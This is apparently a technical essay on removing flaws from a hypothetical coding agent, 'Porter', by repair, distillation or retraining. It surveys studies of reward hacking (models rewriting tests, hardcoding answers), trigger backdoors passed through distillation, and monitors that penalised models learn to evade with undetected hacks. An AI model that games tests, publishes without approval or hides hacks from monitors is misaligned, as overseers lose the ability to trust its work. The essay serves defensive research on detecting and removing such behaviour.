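This filter works best on flattery, because a program can write the corrected examples by deleting the praise. Test editing takes more work, because Porter has to learn to fix the code properly. The hotfix habit will persist unless the repair includes tickets with that label. Stray deletions are so rare that the developers will have few cases to correct.

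### Choosing the situations

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to repair software by imitating a much larger model's runs. The larger model sometimes looked up the repair in the project's Git history, the log of changes to its code. For real faults, the researchers hid every change made after someone reported the fault, and for faults they planted, they removed the whole history. They did not try to detect the lookups themselves. In a trial of 100 tasks, the share of usable runs fell only from 31% to 30%.

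Porter's developers could likewise make the test files read-only while Porter works on distillation tasks. This would remove test edits from the data without anyone having to judge them individually. However, the student would also see no examples of Porter correcting a faulty test.

The developers could also run Porter without permission to delete anything outside the project. Any attempt would then produce an error message. A program can find twenty such messages in 100,000 runs far more easily than a person can find twenty bad deletions among thousands of ordinary ones. The developers would not need to know why Porter makes these deletions, only that it should never make them. Flattery is harder to avoid in this way, because almost any ticket prompts it.

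The obvious filter for the hotfix habit is to leave out tickets with the label. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teacher models to refuse any request containing a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. The researchers then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions, with no examples of triggered refusal.

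Students that imitated the teacher's answers refused 1.3% of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.2% for the original models. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on the same questions refused 31% on average and 85.5% in the worst case. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large and appears in both model families tested. The difference may explain why Dubiński and colleagues' students picked up a trigger from their teacher's probabilities while Dang and colleagues' students picked up none from text.

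Porter's developers would therefore do best to leave out hotfix tickets and have the student imitate Porter's text. This protection seems limited to narrow, conditional habits, because in the same experiments, teachers trained on benchmark questions passed on some of that knowledge through text as well.

The tasks a student trains on also affect its skill. Yang and colleagues lowered a student's accuracy by training it only on problems it usually failed. With the same training software, a weaker student's accuracy rose by 4.6 points on easier problems. A filter that happens to leave mostly difficult tickets could also lower the student's accuracy in on-policy distillation.

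### Dropping whole runs

A developer who can recognise a bad run can discard it. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality runs from a set of about 14,600 successful ones, including runs in which the teacher had cheated by modifying tests. The student's success rate on a benchmark of real software faults rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. That gain is too small to mean much, but the filter evidently did no harm. However, the benchmark measures how many faults the student repairs, not how often it edits tests.

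Dropping whole runs can waste usable data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a filter that judged whole pretraining documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine. The waste would be greater with Porter's flattery, since the developers would lose nine runs in ten because of one sentence in each.

Filtering may also discard the most useful runs. If Porter edits tests mainly when a fault is difficult, dropping those runs leaves the student with few examples of difficult faults. Including runs in which the teacher failed without cheating can make up some of the loss. Tao and colleagues added 4,000 runs in which the teacher had found the right file but failed to repair it, and the student's success rate rose to 42.2%.

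The developers could catch the hotfix habit at this stage even without knowing about the label that triggers it. A program could flag every run in which Porter publishes code without first asking for approval, and the developers would probably notice the label when they read the flagged tickets. This works only if the distillation tasks include hotfix tickets and the developers think to check the approval rule.

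### Filtering by outcome

Many developers keep runs that succeed and discard those that fail. This is a poor filter for reward hacking, because a successful hack looks like a success. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment to measure the consequences. The model must combine a given set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem, by changing the numbers or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The researchers can check exactly whether the model solved the original problem, which is seldom possible in ordinary programming tasks.

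The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated without encouragement when it could not find a solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks.

Eight models first underwent reinforcement learning without distillation, using a reward based on the test, and only two learned to cheat. The other models then trained on o4-mini's filtered attempts before undergoing the same reinforcement learning. They hardly ever cheated after distillation alone. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80–90%, and the rate passed 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, while Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

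The cheating also spread to other tasks. On a standard set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B originally cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After both stages of training, it cheated in 38%, usually by writing the expected answers into its code.

Another experiment varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Reducing it to 5% lowered the final cheating rate in two models but only delayed the rise in a third. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, while both reached roughly 45–52% with 10% or 20% hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% at every percentage tested, though more slowly at the lower ones.

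Removing every hack worked much better. The researchers used the exact check to delete the hacks from the distillation data for Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the same reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model properly solved about 78% of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried.

Porter's developers have no exact check, but they can try the original tests on the code from each run. If the code passes only the edited tests, either Porter cheated or the original test was wrong, and someone has to decide which. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the developers have to do such checks only once, on a fixed set of runs. A corrected reward needs a check on every run throughout reinforcement learning.

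### Gradient fingerprints

The hacks in Countdown leave an edited file behind, but a model can also take an answer from a leaked hint and write plausible reasoning that never mentions the hint. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) look for such cases by examining how training on a response would change the model.

1. Choose the five layers of the network in which the internal representation changes most.
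2. Attach a small set of extra weights to those layers and calculate the gradient, the direction in which to move these weights to make the response more likely.
3. Compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Read the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

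Each response then gets a score

S = exp(−d_hack) / ( exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest) )

where d_hack and d_honest are its squared distances from the two centres. A score near 1 suggests a hack. In the experiments, a strong language model stood in for the expert in the last step.

The researchers tested the fingerprint method on mathematics and programming problems with leaked answers, and on multiple-choice logic questions whose answers a model could guess. They compared it with a language model that read the reasoning, and with TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already give the right answer. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of hacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On programming, the fingerprint method scored about 80%, TRACE about 60% and the language model about 10%. On logic, the scores were about 80%, 60%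 and 40%, respectively.

They then stopped reinforcement learning partway, sampled responses from the model, kept those with correct final answers, and used the method to filter out suspected hacks. They fine-tuned the same model on the remaining responses. The table shows how often the model solved new problems without relying on the leaked answer.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
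| Before filtered fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Gradient fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning with no leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Fingerprints worked best of the three filters but recovered only part of the lost ability. On mathematics, 88% of the responses they kept were honest, compared with 71% for TRACE. The other 12% were hacks, ten times the share that was enough to corrupt some of Khalifa and colleagues' students. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a developer planning more reinforcement learning should not consider such data clean.

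The experiment was also a repair in place, since it trained the model on its own filtered responses. Porter's developers could use the same filter on data for a fresh network, most naturally to remove test editing. It would probably not find stray deletions. Wang and colleagues report that detection became worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. Twenty deletions in 100,000 runs would be a far more uneven split, with the unwanted behaviour in the minority.

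### Masking single decisions

Developers can keep a run but exclude its bad steps from the loss. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) uses a marker δᵢ, which is 0 if step i was an error and 1 otherwise. In simplified form, the student minimises

L(θ) = −Σᵢ δᵢ · ln π_θ(step i | everything before it)

A masked step adds nothing to the sum, but it stays in the student's input for the next step. The student can therefore learn how the teacher recovered from a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

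Tao and colleagues used error messages from the terminal to decide which steps to mask. They ignored messages from reproducing a fault or running tests, since failures are normal in that work. Masking raised the smaller student's success rate from 40.2% to 42.2% and the larger one's from 50.4% to 52.6%. Porter's developers could similarly use permission errors to find and mask blocked deletions.

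Masking also means that flattering reports don't have to be discarded. A program could mask the opening praise and keep the rest, but the student would then get no training in how to open a report and would rely on the base model's habits. On hotfix tickets, the developers could mask the step in which Porter publishes without approval.

Test editing is less suited to masking. If they masked only the edit, the student would still imitate the report that follows, in which Porter says all the tests pass. They would need to either drop the run or mask everything after the edit as well.

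In on-policy distillation, developers mask parts of the student's own text, and they should not use the teacher's scores to choose which parts. Cui and colleagues ranked a student's responses by the teacher's average score before training. Responses with higher scores were more often correct in a successful pairing, but less often correct in the pairing that collapsed into repetition. Masking the repetitive responses allowed the student to recover.

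### How the direction of KL affects inherited errors

The remaining option is to leave the data alone and change how the student learns from it. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the direction of the KL divergence determines which of a teacher's errors the student copies. In their task, a model receives eight products or reviews and has to return a list with a score for each. They fine-tuned teachers on data in which 20% of the lists were missing the last item, so the teachers learned to end about a fifth of their lists one item early. The students did this in at most one of 808 samples.

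They then ran on-policy distillation in four model families for 42 steps of 128 prompts each, changing only the direction of the KL divergence. The table shows how many percentage points the student's error rate rose.

| Student and teacher | Teacher's error rate | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B from 4B | 19.4% | +13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 3B from 8B | 21.8% | +19.6 | 0 |
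| Qwen3.5, 0.8B from 9B | 22.0% | +19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B from 9B | 22.0% | +16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B from 9B | 22.0% | +14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7B from 32B | 20.8% | +23.4 | 0 |

The same split appeared when the teacher repeated an item's identifier or put a wrong number in a database query. It also held across teachers that ended lists early in 2% to 78% of samples.

Both directions have the same best solution, which is to copy the teacher exactly. They differ in how quickly the student gets there. Let q be the teacher's probability of making the error at the decisive point and p the student's. With learning rate η, one visit to that point changes the student's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by about

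forward: 2η · (q − p)

reverse: 2η · p(1 − p) · [ ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p)) ]

Suppose q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007. Leaving out η, the forward push is 2 · (0.2 − 0.0007) ≈ 0.4. For the reverse push, the log-odds of q and p are about −1.39 and −7.26, so the bracket is 5.88. Multiplying this by 2 · 0.0007 · 0.9993 gives about 0.008, which is nearly fifty times smaller than the forward push because of the factor p. If the student already made the error 10% of the time, the forward and reverse pushes would be 0.20 and 0.15.

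The researchers checked this explanation by changing the size of the push at that one decision. When they made the reverse push as large as the forward one, every student in both pairings they tested acquired the error. On Qwen3, tripling the reverse push was enough for a rise of about 7 points.

They also tried the opposite, shrinking the forward push to the size of the reverse one. On Llama this stopped the error from passing to the student, but on Qwen3 it only halved the transfer, because training on the rest of the list also moved the student towards the error. So masking one bad decision may not be enough when the student matches the teacher's probabilities everywhere else.

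The formula correctly predicts which way the result moves and where it ends up, but not how fast it gets there. For the clean Qwen3 student under reverse KL, it predicts a rise of 1.7 points in 42 steps, but the observed rise was almost zero.

### Where reverse KL stops protecting the student

Reverse KL delays an error more than it blocks it. After Li and colleagues trained eight Qwen3 students for 210 steps, three made the error about as often as the teacher, and the other five almost never made it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students acquired the error. The usual version of reverse KL scores only the token the student wrote. A version that scored every possible token passed the error to all five Qwen3 students trained with it.

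A student that already makes the error, even rarely, gets little protection. Within the original 42 steps, the error rate rose by 11.7 points on average in Qwen3 students that started at 0.11%, but by only 1 point in those that started at 0.05%. For one Qwen3.5 student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

Distilling a common decision can also transfer a rare one. The researchers trained a student that often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Reverse KL against a teacher with the early-stopping error corrected the overrun, but it also taught the student to stop early in 9% of samples. A teacher without the error corrected the overrun just as well without teaching the student to stop early.

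The developers also cannot safely add a little forward KL as a hedge, because a mixture with only 5% forward KL raised the error rate by 9.6 points.

A base model will sometimes praise the person it is writing to, publish without asking or change a failing test, so reverse KL would probably pass on these three of Porter's four flaws. It protects better against errors that the student would never make by itself. Stray deletions, the fourth flaw, may be of this kind, but Porter makes them so rarely that even a perfect copy would make only one per 5,000 tasks.

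Reverse KL may similarly delay rare skills, such as Porter's ability to rescue a half-finished database migration. Li and colleagues tested only errors, but Tang and Yang's results with facts support this possibility.

Li and colleagues recommend measuring, before distillation begins, how often the student makes each of the teacher's errors. Developers would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 0.1% of outputs.

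### Auditing on sampled outputs

*Greedy* evaluation, in which the model always writes its most likely next token, makes results easy to reproduce but can hide errors. If a student ends its list early with probability 0.2, its most likely choice is still to continue, so greedy evaluation shows no error. Qwen3 students trained with forward KL produced valid lists 99.7% of the time under greedy evaluation, but their sampled outputs ended early about 13% of the time. In Llama and Olmo students, greedy evaluation did reveal part of the problem.

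Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a flaw that has become the most likely choice. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B cheated in 96.3% of greedy attempts and 85.0% of sampled ones. Porter's developers should test the student with the sampling settings its users will have.

The check can also miss the flaw. Mansurov and colleagues first searched their students' answers for the exact refusal sentence that the teachers used. They found it in 0% of answers from every student, including one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests, because the students worded their refusals differently. A student of Porter might also flatter with phrases that Porter never used, and a search for Porter's usual compliments would miss them.

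Quality scores can also miss failures. Li and colleagues studied 13 groups of checkpoints that each contained both healthy and failing students. Choosing the checkpoint with the best rankings among readable outputs picked a failing one in 62% of groups, compared with 30% for a random choice. The sample is small, but the cause is clear, because the score ignored failed outputs. Scoring unreadable outputs as zero avoided the mistake in every group.

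### What a filter cannot recognise

A filter removes only what it can recognise. If a fraction f of runs contains the flaw and the filter catches a fraction r of those, the share left in the data is

f(1 − r) / (1 − f·r)

If Porter edits tests in one run out of ten and a filter catches 90% of those runs, about 1.1% of the remaining runs would still contain an edit, which is close to the level in Khalifa and colleagues' data. The filter would need to catch about 99% to reduce that share to 0.1%.

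The edits that remain would also be the ones that look most like ordinary work, so the student would see only persuasive examples. Later reinforcement learning with the same detector could make this worse. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that models trained with hacks filtered out or penalised kept hacking, almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed.

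The developers first need a way to bring out a rare or triggered flaw. For stray deletions, they could fill the folders around each project with old files that look safe to delete, and record every attempt that the permissions block. For the hotfix habit, they could vary the labels, customers and deadlines on otherwise identical tickets and compare what Porter does. Both methods require some idea of what might go wrong. If Porter has a fifth flaw that nobody suspects, filters aimed at the first four will remove it only by luck.

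Even an imperfect filter still lowers the number of bad examples, and in two of Khalifa and colleagues' three small models, fewer hacks in the data meant less cheating later. Redwood Research suggests several layers of review, with a cheap AI model reading every run and people judging the most doubtful cases. Because distillation takes little compute, the developers could also repeat it, leaving out a different part of the data each time, to see which part the flaw depends on. That could reveal bad runs that no reviewer had noticed.

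Porter's developers could also train several students on the same data and keep the best one. Five of the eight Qwen3 students in the 210-step experiment avoided the error, and Dang and colleagues' students varied widely from run to run.

According to the proposal, repeated attempts are valuable only if the developers have some signal of whether they work. A few dozen sampled reports would be enough to compare two students on flattery. But to have a 95% chance of seeing even one stray deletion at Porter's present rate, the developers would need to sample about 15,000 tasks per student.

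## Whether the flaw comes back

Porter's student might pass every test after distillation and still develop one of Porter's flaws later, because its developers will keep training it. Whether the flaw comes back depends largely on what caused it in Porter.

Some flaws result from random choices in one training run, such as the order of the tasks, and might never have appeared with other choices. Other flaws come from a fault in the reward or the training environment, as Porter's test editing does. A flaw can also come from the training method or the architecture, in which case most networks trained or designed that way develop it. Redwood Research's worst case, in which capable systems develop the flaw whatever examples they learn from, is an example of this last kind.

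| Cause | Repair in place | Distillation into a fresh network | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of one run | Can work, but may leave traces in the weights | Works if the data does not pass the flaw on | Works |
| Faulty reward or environment | Lasts only until training resumes under the same conditions | Same as for repair | The flaw develops again |
| Tendency of the method or architecture | Fixes the cases it covers and leaves similar ones | The flaw can develop as the student gains skill | The flaw develops again |

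Starting from new weights is enough to remove the flaw only if the flaw arose by accident. If it had either of the other two causes, the developers also have to change the reward, the tasks or the way they train.

They can look for the cause by repeating Porter's reinforcement learning from the base model with different random choices. Suppose they do this five times and the hotfix habit appears in every run. If chance produced the habit in only a fifth of runs, it would appear in all five about once in 3,000 sets of five, so they could rule out an accident. They could then change the reward or the tickets and see whether the habit still appears.

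### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment shows how a training environment can produce the same flaw repeatedly. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

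The behaviour was consistent across random seeds, so it was not an accident. It came from the levels rather than the reward. Agents earned the reward only for reaching the coin, but in these levels running right earned the same reward as going for the coin, and it appears to have been easier to learn.

When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin far less often, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Other tasks need more variety. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese was always in the top right corner, and agents learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area.

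Filtering could not have solved this problem for a student. Every successful run on the original levels ends at the coin, so there are no bad runs to remove, and a student that imitated them could easily learn to move to the right instead of seeking the coin.

These researchers trained new agents on the changed levels, so their results don't show how easily an existing agent would change its goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, comes closer to testing repair in place. Its agent trained on the original levels, then continued learning on the changed ones without reward information. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly.

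Porter's hotfix habit could have a similar origin. Suppose a simulated manager in the training environment approved every hotfix request. Porter would then earn the same reward whether or not it asked, and not asking takes fewer steps. The developers could add hotfix tickets on which the manager refuses, and penalise Porter for publishing anyway. They would need those tickets whether they repaired Porter, distilled it or started again.

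### Go programs hardened by further training

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and learned mostly by playing against itself. Yet it misjudges whether its opponent can capture a group of stones that forms a ring, which amateur players learn to handle easily. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove this weakness. They checked each one by training an *adversary*, a second program whose only purpose was to beat the defended one.

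KataGo's developer tried the first remedy in the program's main training run. From December 2022, 0.08% of its practice games began from handwritten positions containing rings, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat them. One exploited a weakness unrelated to rings, which older KataGo networks also had. The developer then added positions from two of the new adversaries, which cut one's win rate from 65% to 3% and the other's from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, and it won 75% of its games against the updated network.

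The second remedy alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo soon beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at moderate levels of search, but an adversary trained against the final version still beat it. The final version was also somewhat weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the version it started from.

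The third remedy was a new architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have trouble with a ring that spans much of the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced the main part of the network with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. They trained it from random weights until it played at about the level of the best human professionals.

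The table gives the share of games each program lost to the adversary trained against it. "Visits" measure how much a program searches before each move.

| Program | Remedy | Lost at 4,096 visits | Lost at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 97% | not given |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice from positions with rings | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Practice against successive adversaries | 59% | 42% |
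| Transformer | New architecture and random weights | not given | 78% |

Further training helped but did not remove the weakness. The nine-round program is the clearest case of repairing an existing network, because it started from the 2022 network's weights, while the May 2024 network has a newer convolutional design. The table does not prove that the transformer is the most fragile, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 20,000 for each of the other networks.

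Nearly a year and a half of extra positions helped KataGo less than randomly placing the coin in 2% of the levels helped the CoinRun agents, because the extra positions were less varied. Random placement puts the coin in many different places, while positions taken from known attacks cover only those attacks, and rings can differ in size, location and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues found that what KataGo learned about one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next, although a human would see little difference between them. Porter's developers could make the same mistake if they trained it to ask for approval on tickets labelled "hotfix" and varied nothing else.

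### What the new architecture shows

Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only on games that transformer networks had played against themselves, so that it could not copy the weakness from KataGo's games. It also inherited no weights from KataGo, but it still developed the weakness early in training. It lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which had never trained against it. A new convolutional network, trained with similar settings as a control, also developed the weakness. The weakness is very unlikely to be an accident, since it appeared in both new runs and in several other developers' Go programs.

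The same experiment also comes close to testing distillation. The researchers started with a small transformer and twice replaced it with a larger one. Each larger network started from random weights and first trained on games its smaller predecessors had played, learning to match their search results and predict the winner. The vulnerability dropped at each change of network but rose again quickly during this stage, so the new network picked up the flaw along with the skill before it had played any games of its own.

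Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the flaw, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suspect self-play, because an agent that always faces an equally strong opponent that makes decisions the same way may never explore the situations that would expose its mistake.

Architecture can still affect how severe a weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Each played 720 games against the original adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70.4% of its games, and the mixed one lost 23.9%.

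That is an improvement with the data held constant, but the test was easier than Tseng and colleagues' because nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed network. The result also makes it harder to blame self-play, since the convolutional network had learned from human games and still lost most of the time. Some of those losses may only reflect weak play, because the network was fairly small.

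KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, says they analyze games better and misread complicated fights less often. This is encouraging, but ordinary games are a poor test of a weakness that a specially trained opponent exploits.

The Go results suggest that Porter's developers might not get rid of its stray deletions by starting over. If the deletions came from the way they train agents, a new agent trained the same way would probably make them too.

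### Penalties that leave hidden hacks

Developers often know that a reward is faulty but cannot write a better one. They may then use a *monitor*, a program or second model that flags runs containing the unwanted behaviour. They can lower the reward for flagged runs or leave them out of training. An October 2026 study, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested what happens when the monitor cannot detect the behaviour in some runs.

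The main experiment used Countdown-Code, the arithmetic game in which a model can cheat by changing the problem or its test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a monitor that caught every attempt to replace the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating. Without a remedy, the model learned to replace the test in most runs. With a penalty for flagged runs, it stopped doing so and instead removed one of the test's checks in about 26% of runs. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the same monitor would have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

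The researchers tried penalties and filtering in six simpler environments, with a model of 135 million parameters. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Averaged over the six environments, filtering had about the same effect as a penalty.

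The study's own method uses the monitor to decide which part of the network learns from a run.

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to each layer, one permanent and one removable.
2. Let the model work with both sets switched on, and give it the ordinary reward even when it cheats.
3. If the monitor flags a run, update only the removable set. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the permanent set switched on, in a separate environment where cheating is impossible.
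5. At the end of training, delete the removable set.

In simplified form, the two sets follow the gradients

g_permanent = ∇[ L_unflagged + 0 · L_flagged + L_separate ]

g_removable = ∇[ L_unflagged + 2 · L_flagged ]

where each L is the training loss on one group of runs. Before the deletion, Qwen3-8B replaced the test in up to 38% of runs. Afterwards its cheating rate of any kind was close to zero, and it honestly solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. When the researchers updated both sets on every run and then deleted one, the model still cheated in about 22% of runs, so the deletion alone does not explain the result.

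The method probably worked partly because the obvious hack continued to earn full reward. Hidden hacks earned nothing extra, so the reward did not favour them. In some of the simpler environments, however, models produced undetected hacks throughout training and the method still worked, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

They also adapted the method to imitation, which is closer to distillation. Qwen3-32B learned from other models' programming runs, half of which contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of the cheating runs. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The original model cheated on about 30% of those tasks, and so did a model trained on the data with all the cheating runs removed. Without that prompt, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so the benefit in ordinary use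 is less clear. Each result comes from a single training run.

The researchers chose environments in which penalties fail, and their reinforcement-learning monitors followed simple rules. Their method often produced a less skilled model than a penalty did, and it can fail if the model cheats in every run, because then there is no honest work to learn from. For Porter's developers, the penalty result is a warning about what can happen, not an estimate of how often it does.

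### When reinforcement learning resumes

Repair and distillation both change how often an agent shows a flaw, but neither changes how much reward the flaw earns. Suppose an agent takes a bad action with probability p, and this action earns d more reward than the good one. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the log-odds of the bad action change at the rate

d/dt ln( p/(1 − p) ) = η · d · p(1 − p)

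where η is the learning rate, t counts updates and the d on the right is the difference in reward. If the action makes no difference to the reward, p stays where it is, as in the weaning example. If it earns extra reward, p rises, slowly at first because the agent seldom tries the action. Starting from p₀, it reaches one half after

t = [ 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln( (1 − p₀)/p₀ ) ] / (ηd)

With ηd = 1, this takes about 13 units of training from a starting rate of 10%, 108 from 1% and 1,013 from 0.1%. Cutting the starting rate tenfold therefore makes the flaw take eight or nine times as long to return. Many developers of language models divide rewards by their spread among several attempts at the same task, which in this example would reduce that factor to between three and four.

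Delaying the flaw's return can still work as well as removing it if the delay outlasts the training run, because a student that never tries the bad action cannot learn that it is rewarded. This would explain why Khalifa and colleagues' student stayed almost free of cheating after they removed every hack from its data, even though they trained it on a reward it could still exploit. But the flaw could return with a longer run or a new set of tasks.

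To keep Porter from learning to edit tests again, the developers therefore need to protect the tests before any further reinforcement learning, whichever network they keep. If they used removable neurons instead, they would have to add a new set each time they resumed training on the faulty reward, because the old set would be gone and new hacks would otherwise change the permanent weights. Flattery and unapproved releases do not affect Porter's original reward, so resumed training would not directly increase either, but it could still revive them if traces remained in the repaired Porter's weights.

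Developers who resume training also need a check that the training doesn't use. If Porter's reward includes a penalty from one monitor, Porter may learn to make test edits that the monitor misses. A second monitor, or a person who reads a random sample of runs, would have a better chance of finding them.

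## What each course costs

A restart is the only course that takes nothing from the flawed agent, so the flaw should return only if its cause is still in place. A restart can also cost less than the first training run because it can skip the many design mistakes made the first time, which weakens the usual objection that restarting is too expensive.

### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The best-documented example is OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 agent that trained for ten months. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the work needed to avoid restarting training each time the code or the game changed. The team moved the agent to a new version of the game only eight days before its match against the world champions.

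When a change altered the network's inputs, outputs or size, the team performed *surgery*. They calculated weights for the new network so that it would behave like the old one, exactly where possible and approximately elsewhere:

π_new(o) = π_old(o) for every observation o

Training then continued. The team performed over twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed. Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using only the final version of the game, code and network design.

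| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Surgeries | Over twenty | None |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun, which was trained from scratch, used about a fifth of the first agent's compute and was still improving when the team stopped it. The first agent had levelled off at a lower standard, so keeping its weights had limited its skill as well as taking extra effort.

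Restarting after every change, however, would have lengthened the project. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts would have stretched it from 10 months to 40. They assume two months per restart, although the dates they give for Rerun are less than four weeks apart. Even at 25 days each, twenty restarts would have taken over 16 months. Rerun also depended on what the team had learned from the first run. A restart therefore takes the least time late in a project, when the developers have stopped changing the task and the reward.

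For Porter, a full restart would mean pretraining a language model again. A partial restart from the base model would repeat only the reinforcement learning. If lessons from the first run saved as much as they did for Rerun, the partial restart would take about a fifth of the compute used for the original reinforcement learning. Distillation can take much less compute.

### What reuse costs

In the case closest to Porter's, Thinking Machines distilled a model trained with reinforcement learning back into its own base model. The company estimates that distillation used 1–2% as much compute as the reinforcement learning. Distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, and it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, which reduced compute further.

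According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), each update in on-policy distillation takes about as much computing as one in reinforcement learning, or slightly more if the teacher is larger than the student. The total depends heavily on the length of the student's answers. Porter's runs can last for hours, so its developers may not get the same saving in computing as on mathematics problems.

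The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter model further on mathematics and programming. The model had already learned from a teacher's outputs. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and raised its score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and raised it to 74.4%. These totals exclude the GPU-hours used to produce the starting model.

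In *Introducing MiMo-V2-Flash*, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi makes a stronger claim for its multi-teacher method, which it says can match the teachers with less than a fiftieth of the compute that the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require. The announcement does not break the figure down.

| New network | Relative cost | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun, trained from random weights | About 20% | Compute for OpenAI Five's whole training |
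| Agarwal and colleagues' guided Atari student | 2.5% | Frames of play used to train its teacher |
| Thinking Machines' student, starting from its teacher's base model | 1–2% | Compute for the teacher's reinforcement learning |
| 8-billion-parameter student in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 10% | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on the same student |
| Xiaomi's student of several teachers | Under 2% | Compute for the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

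The percentages do not all have the same base, so ranking them means little. For comparison, fine-tuning Nature DQN took 5% of the frames needed to train an equally good agent from scratch, and kickstarting with expert teachers reached one particular score in about a tenth of the usual frames.

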